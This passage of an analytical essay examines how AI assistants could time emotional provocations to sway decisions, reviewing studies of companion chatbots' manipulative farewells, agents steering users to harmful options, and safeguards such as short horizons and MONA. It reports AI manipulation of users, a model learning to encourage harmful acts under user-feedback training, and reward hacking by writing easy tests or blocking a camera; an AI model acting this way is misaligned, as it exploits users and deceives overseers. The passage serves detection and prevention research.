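Long steps can also distort the graph if the analyst uses software to learn it from data. Nodelman, Shelton and Koller (2012), in *Learning Continuous Time Bayesian Networks*, caution that the learned structure may depend as much on the chosen step as on the process itself. Suppose the analyst has arousal readings from minutes 0, 20 and 40, and the assistant sends its warning in minute 59. The warning predicts the purchase and the readings don't, so the software would probably draw an arrow directly from the warning to the purchase. The graph would contain no path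 through arousal, so the path criterion would again miss the incentive.

### A rule of thumb and its price

If a step lasts one half-life, the average gain in the last step is 72% of the gain at the checkout. With steps half as long, it is 85%. An analyst whose steps are no longer than the half-life will therefore miss an incentive only if the gain at the checkout is less than about 1.4 times the cost.

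Longer steps are enough if the influence is cheap. When a step lasts several half-lives, the average gain exceeds the cost as long as

$$\Delta < 1.44 \times \text{half-life} \times \frac{\text{gain at the checkout}}{\text{cost}}.$$

For the shopping assistant, the limit is about 17 minutes. If a warning cost half as much, it would be about 35 minutes. But an analyst rarely knows the gain in advance, and the half-life varies between people and situations, so it is safer to start from the shortest plausible half-life, which is under two minutes for mild arousal online.

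Thirty-second steps need 40 times as many nodes as twenty-minute steps, and they raise the number of possible warning schedules from 8 to $2^{120}$. An analyst who assumes exponential decay still has to estimate only one carry-over, however short the steps. To check the shape of the decay, though, she has to estimate the effect separately for each step. With 1,000 warned customers and one-minute steps, her estimate for the last minute would rest on about 17 people and have a standard error of 0.12. With five-minute steps, the standard error would be 0.05.

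She can save effort by using short steps only where they matter. Five ten-minute steps followed by ten one-minute steps cover the hour with 15 steps instead of 60. She has to know roughly when the choice will come, and each step needs a carry-over that matches its length. *Reasoning at the Right Time Granularity* (2012) automates a similar idea with an algorithm that finds which parts of a model need finer steps and when. In its tests on networks whose variables change at different speeds, the algorithm gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computing time than uniform steps.

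### Minutes or turns?

If the assistant is a chatbot, it acts only on its turn, so conversation turns may seem a more natural time step than minutes. A diagram with one step per turn would also have no message nodes for minutes in which nobody writes. But turns vary in length, and the customer's alarm may fade while she is away from the screen.

Suppose half of all turns last 20 seconds and half last 20 minutes. The carry-over is 0.89 for the short turns and 0.001 for the long ones. A model with a single carry-over for all turns might use the average, about 0.45, which is wrong for both. Calculating the carry-over from the average turn length, just over ten minutes, would be worse, because it gives 0.03.

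The elapsed time therefore has to enter the diagram as a variable. If $\tau_k$ is the number of minutes between turn $k-1$ and turn $k$, and $h$ is the half-life, then arousal without a new warning is

$$A_k = 2^{-\tau_k/h}\,A_{k-1}.$$

The diagram needs a node for the elapsed time $\tau_k$, with an arrow to $A_k$. It may also need arrows into $\tau_k$, because a long message takes longer to read and an anxious customer may reply faster. If the chatbot's messages affect $\tau_k$, the chatbot can have an instrumental control incentive on it too. After alarming a customer, the chatbot would gain by keeping its next messages short so that she reaches the checkout sooner.

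The chatbot's best policy also depends on whether it sees timestamps. Suppose it warned the customer in the previous turn and she is now at the checkout. If 20 seconds have passed, a second warning would gain 0.03, which is too little to be worthwhile. After 20 minutes, it would gain 0.30. A chatbot that sees only the text can't distinguish these cases, so its best policy is to warn her again every time. With timestamps, it would skip the wasted warnings and gain about 0.009 more per checkout.

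Counting turns would be right if the alarm faded because the conversation moved on rather than because time passed. Distraction seems to shorten emotions, so both may contribute. The analyst could then let the decay depend on elapsed time and on whether the last turn changed the subject.

### Graphs that leave out the lags

An analyst may not know the lags well enough to draw an unrolled diagram. Researchers who study time series have the same problem and use simpler graphs. *Identifiability of total effects from abstractions of time series causal graphs* (Assaad, Devijver and colleagues, 2023) compares what an analyst can work out from two of them. Both simplify the full-time causal graph, which, like the unrolled diagram, has a node for every variable at every moment.

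| Graph | Nodes for arousal | Meaning of an arrow from message to arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time causal graph | one for each minute | a message in one particular minute affects arousal in another particular minute, or in the same one |
| Extended summary causal graph | one for the past and one for the present | the graph shows whether the effect comes within the same minute or later, but not how much later |
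| Summary causal graph | one | the effect comes at some lag |

A summary causal graph may contain cycles. Belciug, Ferreira and Assaad (2025), in *On Efficient Adjustment for Micro Causal Effects in Summary Causal Graphs*, give the example of poor sleep raising stress the next day and stress impairing sleep the following night. The full-time graph has no cycle because each arrow leads forward in time, but the summary graph drops the dates, which leaves arrows in both directions between sleep and stress.

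The static diagram of the shopping assistant resembles a summary graph with decision and utility nodes added. But a summary graph would also have an arrow from arousal to itself, because alarm carries over from one moment to the next, and an arrow from arousal back to the message if the assistant reacts to the customer. A causal influence diagram can represent these effects only if it is unrolled.

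The path criterion can still rule out an incentive on a summary graph. Every arrow in the unrolled diagram has a counterpart there, so if the summary graph has no route from the message through arousal to the utility, the unrolled diagram has no such path at any lag. The analyst must count routes that visit a node twice, or she would miss the case where an assistant alarms a customer, observes her reaction and uses it to choose its next message.

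### Estimating the effect at each lag

Assaad and colleagues ask when an analyst can calculate a total effect from records of a system in use, without an experiment. The total effect here is how a warning at one moment changes the probability of a purchase at a given later moment, through all routes combined. The effect is identifiable from a simpler graph if a single formula gives the right answer in every full-time graph that the simpler graph could represent. Assaad and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes and that causal relations stay the same over time.

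Total effects at any lag are always identifiable from an extended summary graph. For a summary graph, Assaad and colleagues prove this only under certain conditions, which hold when an assistant ignores the customer and sends its warnings at random. The analyst can then estimate the gain at each lag, even though her graph contains no lags, as long as her data include the time of each warning.

An assistant that reacts to the customer doesn't meet the conditions. It may send more warnings to people who are already worried, and such people might have bought insurance anyway. To correct for this, the analyst has to compare customers who were equally alarmed. But if the warning caused the alarm she measures, that comparison removes the effect she wants to estimate. An extended summary graph, unlike a summary graph, shows whether the warning or the alarm came first within the minute, so she knows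 to compare customers by their arousal in the minute before the warning.

Shorter steps would also solve the problem. Assaad and colleagues point out that the two simplified graphs contain the same information if no variable affects another within a single step. Skin conductance takes about three seconds to respond, so one-second steps might be short enough, but an hour would then contain 3,600 steps.

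Assaad and colleagues prove that their conditions are sufficient but leave open whether they are necessary. *Complete Characterization for Adjustment in Summary Causal Graphs of Time Series* (Yvernes, Devijver and Gaussier, 2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for formulas that compare otherwise similar cases. Under these conditions, no such formula works at any lag for the assistant that reacts. The paper also covers cases where causal relations change over time. This matters here because the customer can buy insurance only at the checkout, so her arousal affects purchases in just one minute of the hour.

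Their results also allow for several interventions at once, which can make an effect easier to estimate. Their example asks how the temperatures in a house's living room and bathroom, which both have radiators, affect the temperature in the office. The effect is identifiable if someone sets both thermostats in two consecutive steps, but not if they set them only in the earlier one. Fixing the assistant's later messages wouldn't help in the same way, because the customer's alarm affects her purchase directly.

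The analyst may still be able to separate the alarm's influence from that of the facts in the warning. Ferreira and Assaad (2024), in *Identifiability of Direct Effects from Summary Causal Graphs*, determine when a direct effect, one that doesn't pass through any other variable in the graph, is identifiable in linear models. By their criterion, the direct effects of both the message and arousal on the purchase are identifiable, even if the assistant reacts to the customer. The direct effect of arousal on clicks is not identifiable on a social media feed, where a click can itself change how the user feels. The linear model is only approximate for the shopping assistant, since a second warning adds less to arousal than the first.

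Working from the full-time graph avoids these ambiguities but takes more computation. *Causal Identification in Time Series Models* (2025) shows that examining a fixed number of steps is enough to find every effect that isn't identifiable, however long the time series is. But for three variables that each act at most one step ahead, that number is 524,288, or almost a year of one-minute steps.

### Why equilibrium models miss a passing emotion

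Another way to avoid unrolling is to model only the state a system settles into. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) shows how to derive such a model from equations that describe change over time. Its example is a row of weights connected by springs, with friction. If someone pushes a weight and lets go, all the weights return to their old positions, but if someone holds it in a new place, the others settle in new positions. The equilibrium model describes only the second kind of intervention, which starts at time zero and never ends.

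A warning is more like a push. If arousal $A$ decays towards a baseline $b$ at rate $\gamma$, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\gamma\,(A - b).$$

At equilibrium, the left-hand side is zero, so $A = b$. The warning only changes the starting level of arousal, and the system reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point. The equilibrium model therefore has no arrow from the warning to arousal. The decay rate is also absent, so the model is the same whether the alarm lasts two minutes or two days. Mooij and colleagues note more generally that different dynamics can produce identical causal models.

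The effect of a red banner that stays on the screen throughout the session could appear in an equilibrium model, because the banner might keep arousal permanently above baseline. But if the customer gets used to the banner, her arousal will return to baseline while the banner is still on screen. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) calls this perfect adaptation and shows that it can mislead software that infers causal graphs from equilibrium data. The paper introduces a separate graph for temporary effects, which would be the right one for a banner the customer gets used to.

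*From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to interventions that vary over time. If the customer received a warning every ten minutes, for instance, their arousal would settle into a repeating pattern, jumping to 1 at each warning and falling to 0.03 before the next. The model would still leave out the effect of a single warning, because it describes only what happens in the long run.

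### Models in continuous time

Continuous-time models represent the decay without a fixed time step. *Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (Nodelman, Shelton and Koller, 2013) defines models in which each variable switches between a few states at rates that depend on the current states of its parents. The customer might be either alarmed or calm. If she calms down at a rate of 0.35 per minute, her alarm lasts 2.9 minutes on average and has a 50% chance of ending within two minutes.

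Each customer's alarm ends suddenly, but the average gain from a warning is the same as under exponential decay. The rate at which alarm ends can also depend on what the customer is doing. It might be 0.1 per minute while she imagines being stranded and 0.7 per minute while she compares hotels, so her alarm would last ten minutes on average in the first case and about a minute and a half in the second.

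These networks may contain cycles, and they suit conversations because they can move directly from one message to the next, however long the gap. Nodelman and his co-authors point out that a model with fixed steps has to represent every step in between, even when there is nothing to observe. But exact calculations become difficult in large networks. *Expectation Propagation for Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (2012) offers an approximation that adjusts its level of detail to how fast each part of the system is changing. The analyst no longer has to choose the time step, but the algorithm still has to make a similar choice.

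A local independence graph represents streams of events, such as warnings and purchases. If it has no arrow from warnings to purchases, past warnings don't help predict whether a purchase is about to happen, once everything else in the past is known. *Graphical models for marked point processes based on local independence* (2007) cautions that an arrow doesn't by itself establish causation. Warnings might predict purchases only because the assistant sends them to customers who are about to buy.

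Røysland, Ryalen and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical criteria for the identification of marginal causal effects*, set out when these graphs do have a causal meaning and when an analyst can use existing records to predict what would happen if the timing of a treatment changed. One of their examples compares starting treatment early with starting it late. The same question arises for the shopping assistant, with warnings as the treatment and purchases as the outcome. *Time After Time* (2025) estimates the effects of policies that set both what to do and when.

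Neither continuous-time Bayesian networks nor local independence graphs, as these papers define them, have decision or utility nodes, so an analyst can't apply the path criterion to them directly. She could still use Røysland and colleagues' approach to estimate how many more customers would buy insurance if the assistant sent its warnings later. If sales rose, she would know that the assistant gains from the timing. To find out how much of that gain comes from alarm, she would also need to measure customers' arousal often enough to catch it before it fades.

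## Do AI systems provoke emotion at decision points, and how could one tell?

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, often make an emotional appeal when a user says goodbye. The user is then deciding whether to leave, and an operator that earns money from the time people spend in its app gains if she stays. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied what these apps write at that point and how people respond. He explains in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that a user who says goodbye gives the app "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave". The opened basket on the travel site was a similar signal.

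Their work is good evidence that deployed systems make emotional appeals at a decision point and that these appeals keep people talking. It is weak evidence about timing, because every appeal in their experiments came right after the goodbye.

### What the apps wrote

Harvard Gazette reports that about 11% to 20% of users said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set, though on some apps more than half did so after longer conversations. An app that acts only when a user says goodbye therefore misses most departures.

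For their audit, the researchers ran 200 short chats on each of six popular apps. They started each chat afresh, let the chatbot answer four messages, sent one of several prepared farewells and recorded the reply. Two coders judged 374 of the 1,000 replies from five companion apps (37.4%) to be manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, produced no manipulative replies.

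The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which appeared in about a third of the manipulative replies. Other replies expressed neediness, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something they would miss, or role-played physically restraining them. A few continued the conversation as if the user had not said goodbye. Several of these tactics would hardly raise emotional arousal. Neediness and restraint are the most likely to raise it, and together they appeared in at most 13% of the companion apps' replies.

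The audit also has no baseline. The coders judged only the replies to farewells, so the figures don't show whether the apps were needier or more dramatic at a goodbye than in the middle of a chat. The chats were only a few messages long, so the results are weak evidence of how the apps treat someone who has used them for a year.

### How people responded

The researchers built their own companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4 to test whether such replies keep people talking. Each of 1,161 adults chatted with Jessie for fifteen minutes, then saw a pop-up instruction to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five appeals from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

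In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies in an exchange with a fictional app. They rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The last column of the table comes from this experiment, which used a slightly different neutral reply.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
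|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint at something left unsaid | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five appeals significantly increased how long people stayed and how many messages and words they wrote. The researchers' headline figure, repeated by Harvard Gazette, is that engagement after the goodbye rose up to 14-fold, but this holds for only one measure and one appeal. People who read that Jessie wanted to say one more thing sent nearly sixteen times as many messages as the neutral group. The increase alone is between fourteen and fifteen times the neutral figure, which is probably the source of the 14-fold claim. Calculated the same way, the increase was about fivefold for time and sixfold for words.

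The multiple is so large partly because people who get a polite goodbye write almost nothing more. In absolute terms, the most effective appeal gained 82 seconds and between three and four messages.

Participants also rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived, and how willing they had been to enjoy more conversation. The researchers then estimated how much of each appeal's effect each feeling explained. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect on messages, words and time. Anger explained part of every appeal's effect on messages and words but not on time, which suggests short bursts of complaint or correction. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

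The conversations suggest that people also replied out of politeness. The researchers coded 250 of the conversations in which people had written at least one more message. In three quarters, participants repeated that they were leaving. They answered politely in 43%, sometimes reassuring the chatbot, and reacted negatively in only 15%. Everyone who wrote back after the hint expressed curiosity, as one might expect given that the chatbot had just offered to say one more thing. The questionnaire did not measure politeness, so the estimates could not include it, although it was the most common motive in the messages.

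Part of the appeals' effect may therefore not depend on arousal. Some people stayed a little longer out of courtesy, which doesn't lose half its strength every two minutes. Curiosity about an unfinished remark may be strong, but it probably ends when the chatbot finishes the remark.

There are other reasons for caution about the results on feelings. Participants rated their feelings only after they stopped chatting, so someone who had just written three annoyed messages may have remembered being angrier at the start than she was. The researchers also randomised the replies but not the feelings, and people who are curious by nature may both report more curiosity and write more.

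The null result for guilt may not apply to long relationships. The researchers had expected people to feel little guilt towards a chatbot they had known for fifteen minutes, but *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites research in which Replika users frequently felt compelled to attend to their companion's needs and emotions.

### Longer chats and the cost of an appeal

A further experiment, with 1,160 people, varied the length of the chat before the goodbye. The hint worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it evidently doesn't need a long build-up, as one would expect of a short-lived reaction. But the experiment didn't vary the time between the hint and the decision. Both groups read the hint right after saying goodbye, when they had to decide whether to leave.

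The last column of the table corresponds to the shopping assistant's penalty for each warning. Restraint and neediness raised the intention to quit by 28 and 24 points. The hint, which kept people longest, did not raise it, and had no significant effect on whether people would criticise the app to others or thought its maker deserved a lawsuit. An operator that wanted to keep users both tonight and next month would do best with the hint, one of the least emotional appeals.

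The people who reported these intentions had read someone else's conversation, and nobody checked whether users of real apps leave after such replies. According to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, even the curiosity provoked by a hint does less to prolong a conversation when people perceive an intent to manipulate them. Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), a radio-style interview with De Freitas and others, similarly explains that guilt and coercion have a weaker effect because people often recognise these tactics and become wary.

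### Timing and training remain open

These experiments compare different replies at the same moment, so they don't show that an appeal worked because of when it was sent. Testing that would require sending the same message at different moments, which is difficult here because a message like "You're leaving already?" makes no sense unless the user is leaving.

The audit also doesn't show that training rewarded the appeals. De Freitas and his colleagues leave open whether they arise from optimisation, from developers' instructions or as a by-product of fine-tuning (further training on selected data). Language models have also learned from many human farewells, in which "don't go yet" is a common reply, so a companion might write it without any reward for keeping users. The result for Flourish shows that a chatbot doesn't have to behave like this, but it doesn't show which part of Flourish's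 design is responsible.

### An agent with instructions to manipulate

With other systems, researchers can set the aim themselves. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems. About half had to choose between products, such as fitness trackers, and the rest between ways of coping with a personal problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

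All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A neutral agent had instructions to help the user. A manipulative agent had hidden instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. A third agent had the same aim and a list of eleven psychological tactics, including guilt trips and false urgency.

| Share of cases in which people switched to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
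|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Personal problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The list of tactics made no significant difference to these shares. The agent that had the list relied mainly on pleasant feelings, such as by inviting the user to imagine how happy a product would make her. Such messages made up 30% of its responses about purchases and 46% of those about personal problems. Guilt trips made up about 5% or less, and urgency 3% or less. So a system with a commercial aim may not need to alarm users.

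Sabour and colleagues did not vary timing. They counted tactics over whole conversations, and participants always gave their final ratings after the conversation ended. They also did not measure what people felt from one turn to the next. The experiment took about an hour, including questionnaires and three problems, so a typical conversation probably lasted less than twenty minutes. Pleasant feelings with the eleven-minute half-life that Fan and colleagues found on Twitter could easily have lasted until the rating, but alarm with a two-minute half-life could have lasted that long only if the agent provoked it near the end.

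A useful first step would be to reanalyse the transcripts to see whether appeals in the last two turns moved ratings more than appeals in the first two. The result could be misleading, though, because the agent chose its tactics in response to what the user wrote. If it used its strongest appeals mainly on people who were still hesitating at turn ten, late appeals would seem less effective than they were.

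### Break-ups, donations and disagreements

The most dramatic appeals come from long relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. Their companions coaxed them into continuing, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

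A break-up is a decision point, but the study can't show that appeals are more common then than at other times. The researchers found some participants through public posts about their experiences and asked for excerpts from key moments in the relationship. These excerpts will include emotional scenes at turning points even if the companions are equally emotional on ordinary days. Chen and Hiniker also describe companions that escalated the relationship unprompted, which seems more like a constant style than a reaction to the threat of losing a user.

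The feelings involved may not be short-lived either. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes a Danish man whose chatbot pleaded with him to keep it. He knew the words came from software, but he slept badly after the break-up and reported shaking and crying. Precise timing would matter little for a companion that relied on such lasting feelings.

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes a different decision point, when users decide whether to accept a model's answer. When 244 management consultants challenged a language model's analysis, the model made more appeals to credibility, logic and emotion instead of reconsidering. No subscription or commission depended on the consultants' choice, so this pattern can occur without a commercial reward for the choice.

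Even when an AI system provokes an emotion, it may not change the person's choice. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 360 people talked about charitable giving with chatbots of different personalities. The personalities affected people's emotional state but had no direct effect on how much they donated. The study suggests that they affected donations indirectly, through negative feelings. A lag experiment could check this, since the indirect effect should weaken if people have to wait before they donate.

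Conversely, a choice can change without strong emotion playing any apparent role. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The researchers attribute this to the summaries' more positive framing. If a shopping assistant's sales rise when it sends its message late, the analyst still has to find out whether alarm or some quality of the text caused the increase.

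### The same message at different lags

The most direct test of timing is to send the same message at different times. The experiment with Jessie would need only a small change to do this. A pop-up already fixes the time of the goodbye, so Jessie could write something like "I get lonely when nobody is here" ten minutes, two minutes or thirty seconds beforehand, and then answer the goodbye neutrally. The wording would make sense at each time because the message would never be a reply to the goodbye.

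For the shopping assistant, the test also needs a factual message that gives the same information about cancelled flights in a calm tone. Customers may forget facts as well as calm down, so a late message could increase insurance sales even if it alarmed nobody. The analyst randomly assigns both the tone and the lag, and at each lag she subtracts the effect of the factual message from that of the alarming one. How this difference changes with the lag depends on why the alarming message works.

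| Why the alarming message works | Its extra effect as the lag grows | A further check |
|---|---|---|
| The customer still feels alarmed when she chooses | Shrinks about as fast as her arousal | Distraction before the checkout should shrink it faster |
| She decided while she was alarmed | Stays about the same | An early question about insurance should make it more lasting |
| The information persuades her | No extra effect at any lag | Both messages should sell more than silence |
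| She feels she has to respond | Appears only if the message answers something she has just written | Moving the message one turn earlier should remove it |

In the earlier invented example, alarm adds 30 percentage points to sales at the checkout and about one point when the warning comes ten minutes earlier. If the factual message has no effect, an experiment with four groups of about 70 customers each (alarming or factual, late or early) would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold. Real effects are likely to be smaller. If alarm adds five points at the checkout and nothing ten minutes earlier, each group would need about 2,100 customers, which a large travel site could recruit but most university laboratories could not.

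An experimenter in a laboratory can open the checkout at a fixed time, but real customers choose when to go there, and a warning may make some leave and others hurry. If the analyst looks only at customers who reach the checkout, she may be comparing people who are less affected by warnings with a broader group. She can avoid this by randomly assigning customers to see a warning either on arrival or when they open the basket. She can then compare everyone in the two groups, counting those who leave early as non-buyers.

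A researcher should also measure arousal, preferably in a separate, randomly assigned group, because asking customers how alarmed they feel may shorten their alarm, as putting distress into words did in earlier experiments.

### Randomising the same person many times

A micro-randomised trial repeats the random assignment within each person, often hundreds of times. Mobile health researchers use this design to test phone prompts, such as a suggestion to take a walk. Each time the app could send a prompt, it randomly sends one or sends nothing, then records what the person does shortly afterwards. A companion app could similarly use an emotional or a neutral version of each reply at random and record whether the user was still there two minutes later.

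Let $A_t$ be 1 if the reply at moment $t$ is emotional and 0 if it is neutral, and let $Y_t$ be the outcome in the short window that follows. The trial estimates

$$\beta_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_t(A_1,\dots,A_{t-1},1) - Y_t(A_1,\dots,A_{t-1},0)\,\big].$$

The two terms differ only in the current reply, and the earlier replies remain as they were randomly chosen. If the app always picks the emotional version with the same probability, the analyst can subtract the average outcome after neutral replies from the average after emotional ones. If the probability depends on the situation, she first weights each observation by one over the probability of the version the app sent.

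An analyst can compare $\beta_t$ after a goodbye with $\beta_t$ at other times to see whether emotional replies have more influence near a decision. She has to sort the moments by information the app had before it picked a version, such as the goodbye or an open basket. Sorting them by how soon the user left would mislead her, because the reply may have changed when the user left.

This comparison still doesn't isolate decay, because a user who has just said goodbye may be tired or in a hurry, and either could change how she responds. To test for decay, the analyst can measure the effect of the same randomised reply in successive windows, for instance from zero to two minutes and from ten to twelve. An influence that depends on brief arousal should be almost gone in the second window. If the user is still more likely to be in the conversation then, she may have started a new topic in the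 meantime, a small commitment that could keep her there after the arousal has faded.

Estimates from such a trial depend on how often the app sends emotional messages. In the shopping example, if the trial also sends warnings at random in one of every ten minutes, one more warning at the checkout increases sales by about 24 percentage points on average instead of 30, because some customers are already alarmed. If the trial sends them every other minute on average, the increase is 14 points. An operator could therefore find a modest effect for a message that would have a large effect if customers saw it rarely.

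An operator can run the trial without alarming any additional users. When its system is about to send an emotional message, the app randomly decides whether to send a neutral one instead. The result then applies to the moments when this system makes emotional appeals, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

### Lining up logs at the decision

Auditors often have only records of past conversations. They can still check whether emotional appeals become more common around decisions by marking the decision points, such as goodbyes, opened shopping baskets and cancellation requests, and aligning the conversations at those points. They then calculate the share of replies that contain an emotional appeal at each turn before and after.

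Session averages can hide a strong pattern. Suppose an AI companion makes emotional appeals in 5% of its ordinary replies and 37% of its replies to goodbyes. In a conversation of forty replies with one goodbye, the average is 5.8%, close to that of a companion that makes appeals at a constant 5%. Benchmarks that count whole conversations have the same problem. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulation in chats, cites the benchmark DarkBench, which found manipulative design in roughly half of conversations across fourteen models. That figure doesn't show whether the manipulation came when it could affect a choice.

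Appeals may become more frequent as a conversation goes on, and people tend to say goodbye late, so the auditor also needs comparison moments. For a goodbye at turn thirty, she can use turn thirty of similar conversations that continued. De Freitas and his colleagues could build a simpler baseline from their own audit if they kept the full chats, because each chat contains four replies from before the goodbye. That makes 4,000 replies for the five companion apps. Coders would have to judge the emotional tone and not the tactic, since a reply such as "You're leaving already?" shows that it followed a goodbye.

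A peak in emotional appeals just before a decision is harder to interpret than one just after it. A needy message may prompt the user to say goodbye, in which case the message created the decision point instead of exploiting it.

The auditor can settle part of this by experimenting on the system without human participants. She copies a conversation up to some turn and gives the system two versions of the user's next message, one saying goodbye and one saying, for example, that she is making tea. She collects many replies to each version. If emotional appeals are more common after the goodbye, the system is responding to the sign that the user is leaving. If they are equally common after both messages, the system has a constant emotional style.

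An emotional appeal in response to a goodbye could still be imitation of human farewells. To find out whether reward plays a part, a developer has to compare versions of the model from different stages of training. If the model is imitating people, the appeals should be present before the developer trains it on engagement and change little afterwards. If a reward for longer conversations produces the appeals, they should increase during that training, but not in a copy rewarded for something else, such as users' satisfaction the next day. Outside auditors rarely have these intermediate versions, so they can find out when appeals occur much more easily than why.

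### Simulated users whose arousal fades

Researchers can use simulation to test whether the fading of emotion leads a system to learn when to provoke it. They let a learning system sell insurance to simulated customers whose arousal follows the exponential formula, then change one feature at a time. If arousal never fades, a single warning is equally effective in every minute, so its timing should vary arbitrarily from one training run to the next. If arousal has a half-life of two minutes, the warnings should cluster at the checkout.

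A sharper test is to move the checkout from minute 60 to minute 40 while the conversation still runs for the full hour. After further training, a system that has learned when emotion affects the choice should move its warnings to minute 40, while one that simply ends every session dramatically should keep them at minute 60.

The checkout is the best moment for a warning whatever the half-life of arousal, so the timing of the warnings doesn't show whether the system has learned how fast arousal fades. To test this, the researcher can forbid warnings in the last ten minutes before checkout. A warning sent ten minutes early gains less than one percentage point if the half-life is two minutes, and 7.5 points if it is five minutes. Since each warning also brings the usual loss of five points, a system that has learned the half-life should send no warning in the first case and send one ten minutes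 early in the second.

Developers can use simulated customers to test, before deployment, whether a given training method leads a system to discover and exploit the fading of emotional arousal. They can't use them to measure how quickly real people calm down, because the programmer chooses the rate at which the simulated customers' arousal fades.

Many evaluations now use language models to play the users. *AI Watchdog* mentions ImpactBench, which simulates multi-turn conversations to estimate effects on people, and *CogManip* (2026) bases its multi-turn manipulation benchmark on situations in which emotions fluctuate. A language model playing an alarmed customer has no bodily arousal that fades with time. Unless the prompt states that twenty minutes have passed, its next reply will probably sound just as worried as the last. The researcher therefore has to track the customer's arousal as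 a number outside the model, lower it according to the minutes elapsed, and add the new level to the prompt before each reply.

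## Which safeguards work against a short-lived emotional influence?

A customer may buy insurance after a warning because she is still alarmed at the checkout, or because she agreed to something earlier while alarmed. A safeguard may block only one of these routes. We can check both with the running example, whose numbers are invented. In it, a warning at the checkout adds 0.30 to the probability of a purchase and carries a penalty of 0.05, and the customer's alarm halves every two minutes.

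### Shorter horizons

The optimisation horizon is how far ahead a system counts rewards when it learns which action is best. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that long horizons give a system more opportunities to manipulate people. A recommender can't get a user addicted in one step, but it might over many. A shorter horizon removes strategies that take a long time to produce rewards.

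A one-minute horizon doesn't prevent the checkout warning, because the warning, the purchase and the commission all fall within that minute, so the assistant still nets 0.25. It does prevent the warning in minute 30, which works by getting the customer to say early on that she wants her trip protected. That warning loses the assistant 0.05 at once and gains it 0.06 half an hour later, outside the horizon. But if the assistant can warn her, ask its question and make the final offer all within a minute, a short horizon prevents neither warning.

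*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) found that a language model can learn to manipulate people even when each conversation is a single exchange. The researchers trained a model on the approval of simulated users. Some of these users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The model gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage them.

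Shortening a system's planning horizon can strengthen its incentive to influence users. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), users click on a recommender's clickbait now but trust its recommendations less afterwards. Clickbait is therefore the best choice for a system that looks only one step ahead, but a poor choice for one that looks further. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

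Suppose that each alarming checkout also loses the operator 0.30 in later commissions because some customers never come back. An assistant that counts only today's sale still warns everyone, but one that also counts later visits stays silent because each warning loses a net 0.05. Counting later visits would not protect people from a provocation they don't resent, though. For example, the companion chatbot's hint at something left unsaid kept people talking without making them more inclined to quit.

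Long-term outcomes are also hard to train on. In the simulated dialogues of *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), predictions of whether a user would return barely distinguished candidate replies. Signals within the conversation distinguished them much better, but some are dangerous to reward. When the researchers rewarded only the length of users' messages, signs of distress increased and users ruminated. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, similarly warns that ratings of single sessions favour replies that make people feel better immediately, even when those replies lead to worse outcomes later.

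### What MONA claims to prevent

*MONA* combines a short horizon with a far-sighted overseer. At each step, the system maximises

$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system ignores all rewards from later steps, so any long-term planning has to come from the overseer.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA it did not, because the reward for passing came a step too late to affect how it wrote the tests. In another experiment, an agent could block a camera and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera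 Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirms from the released data that the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA.

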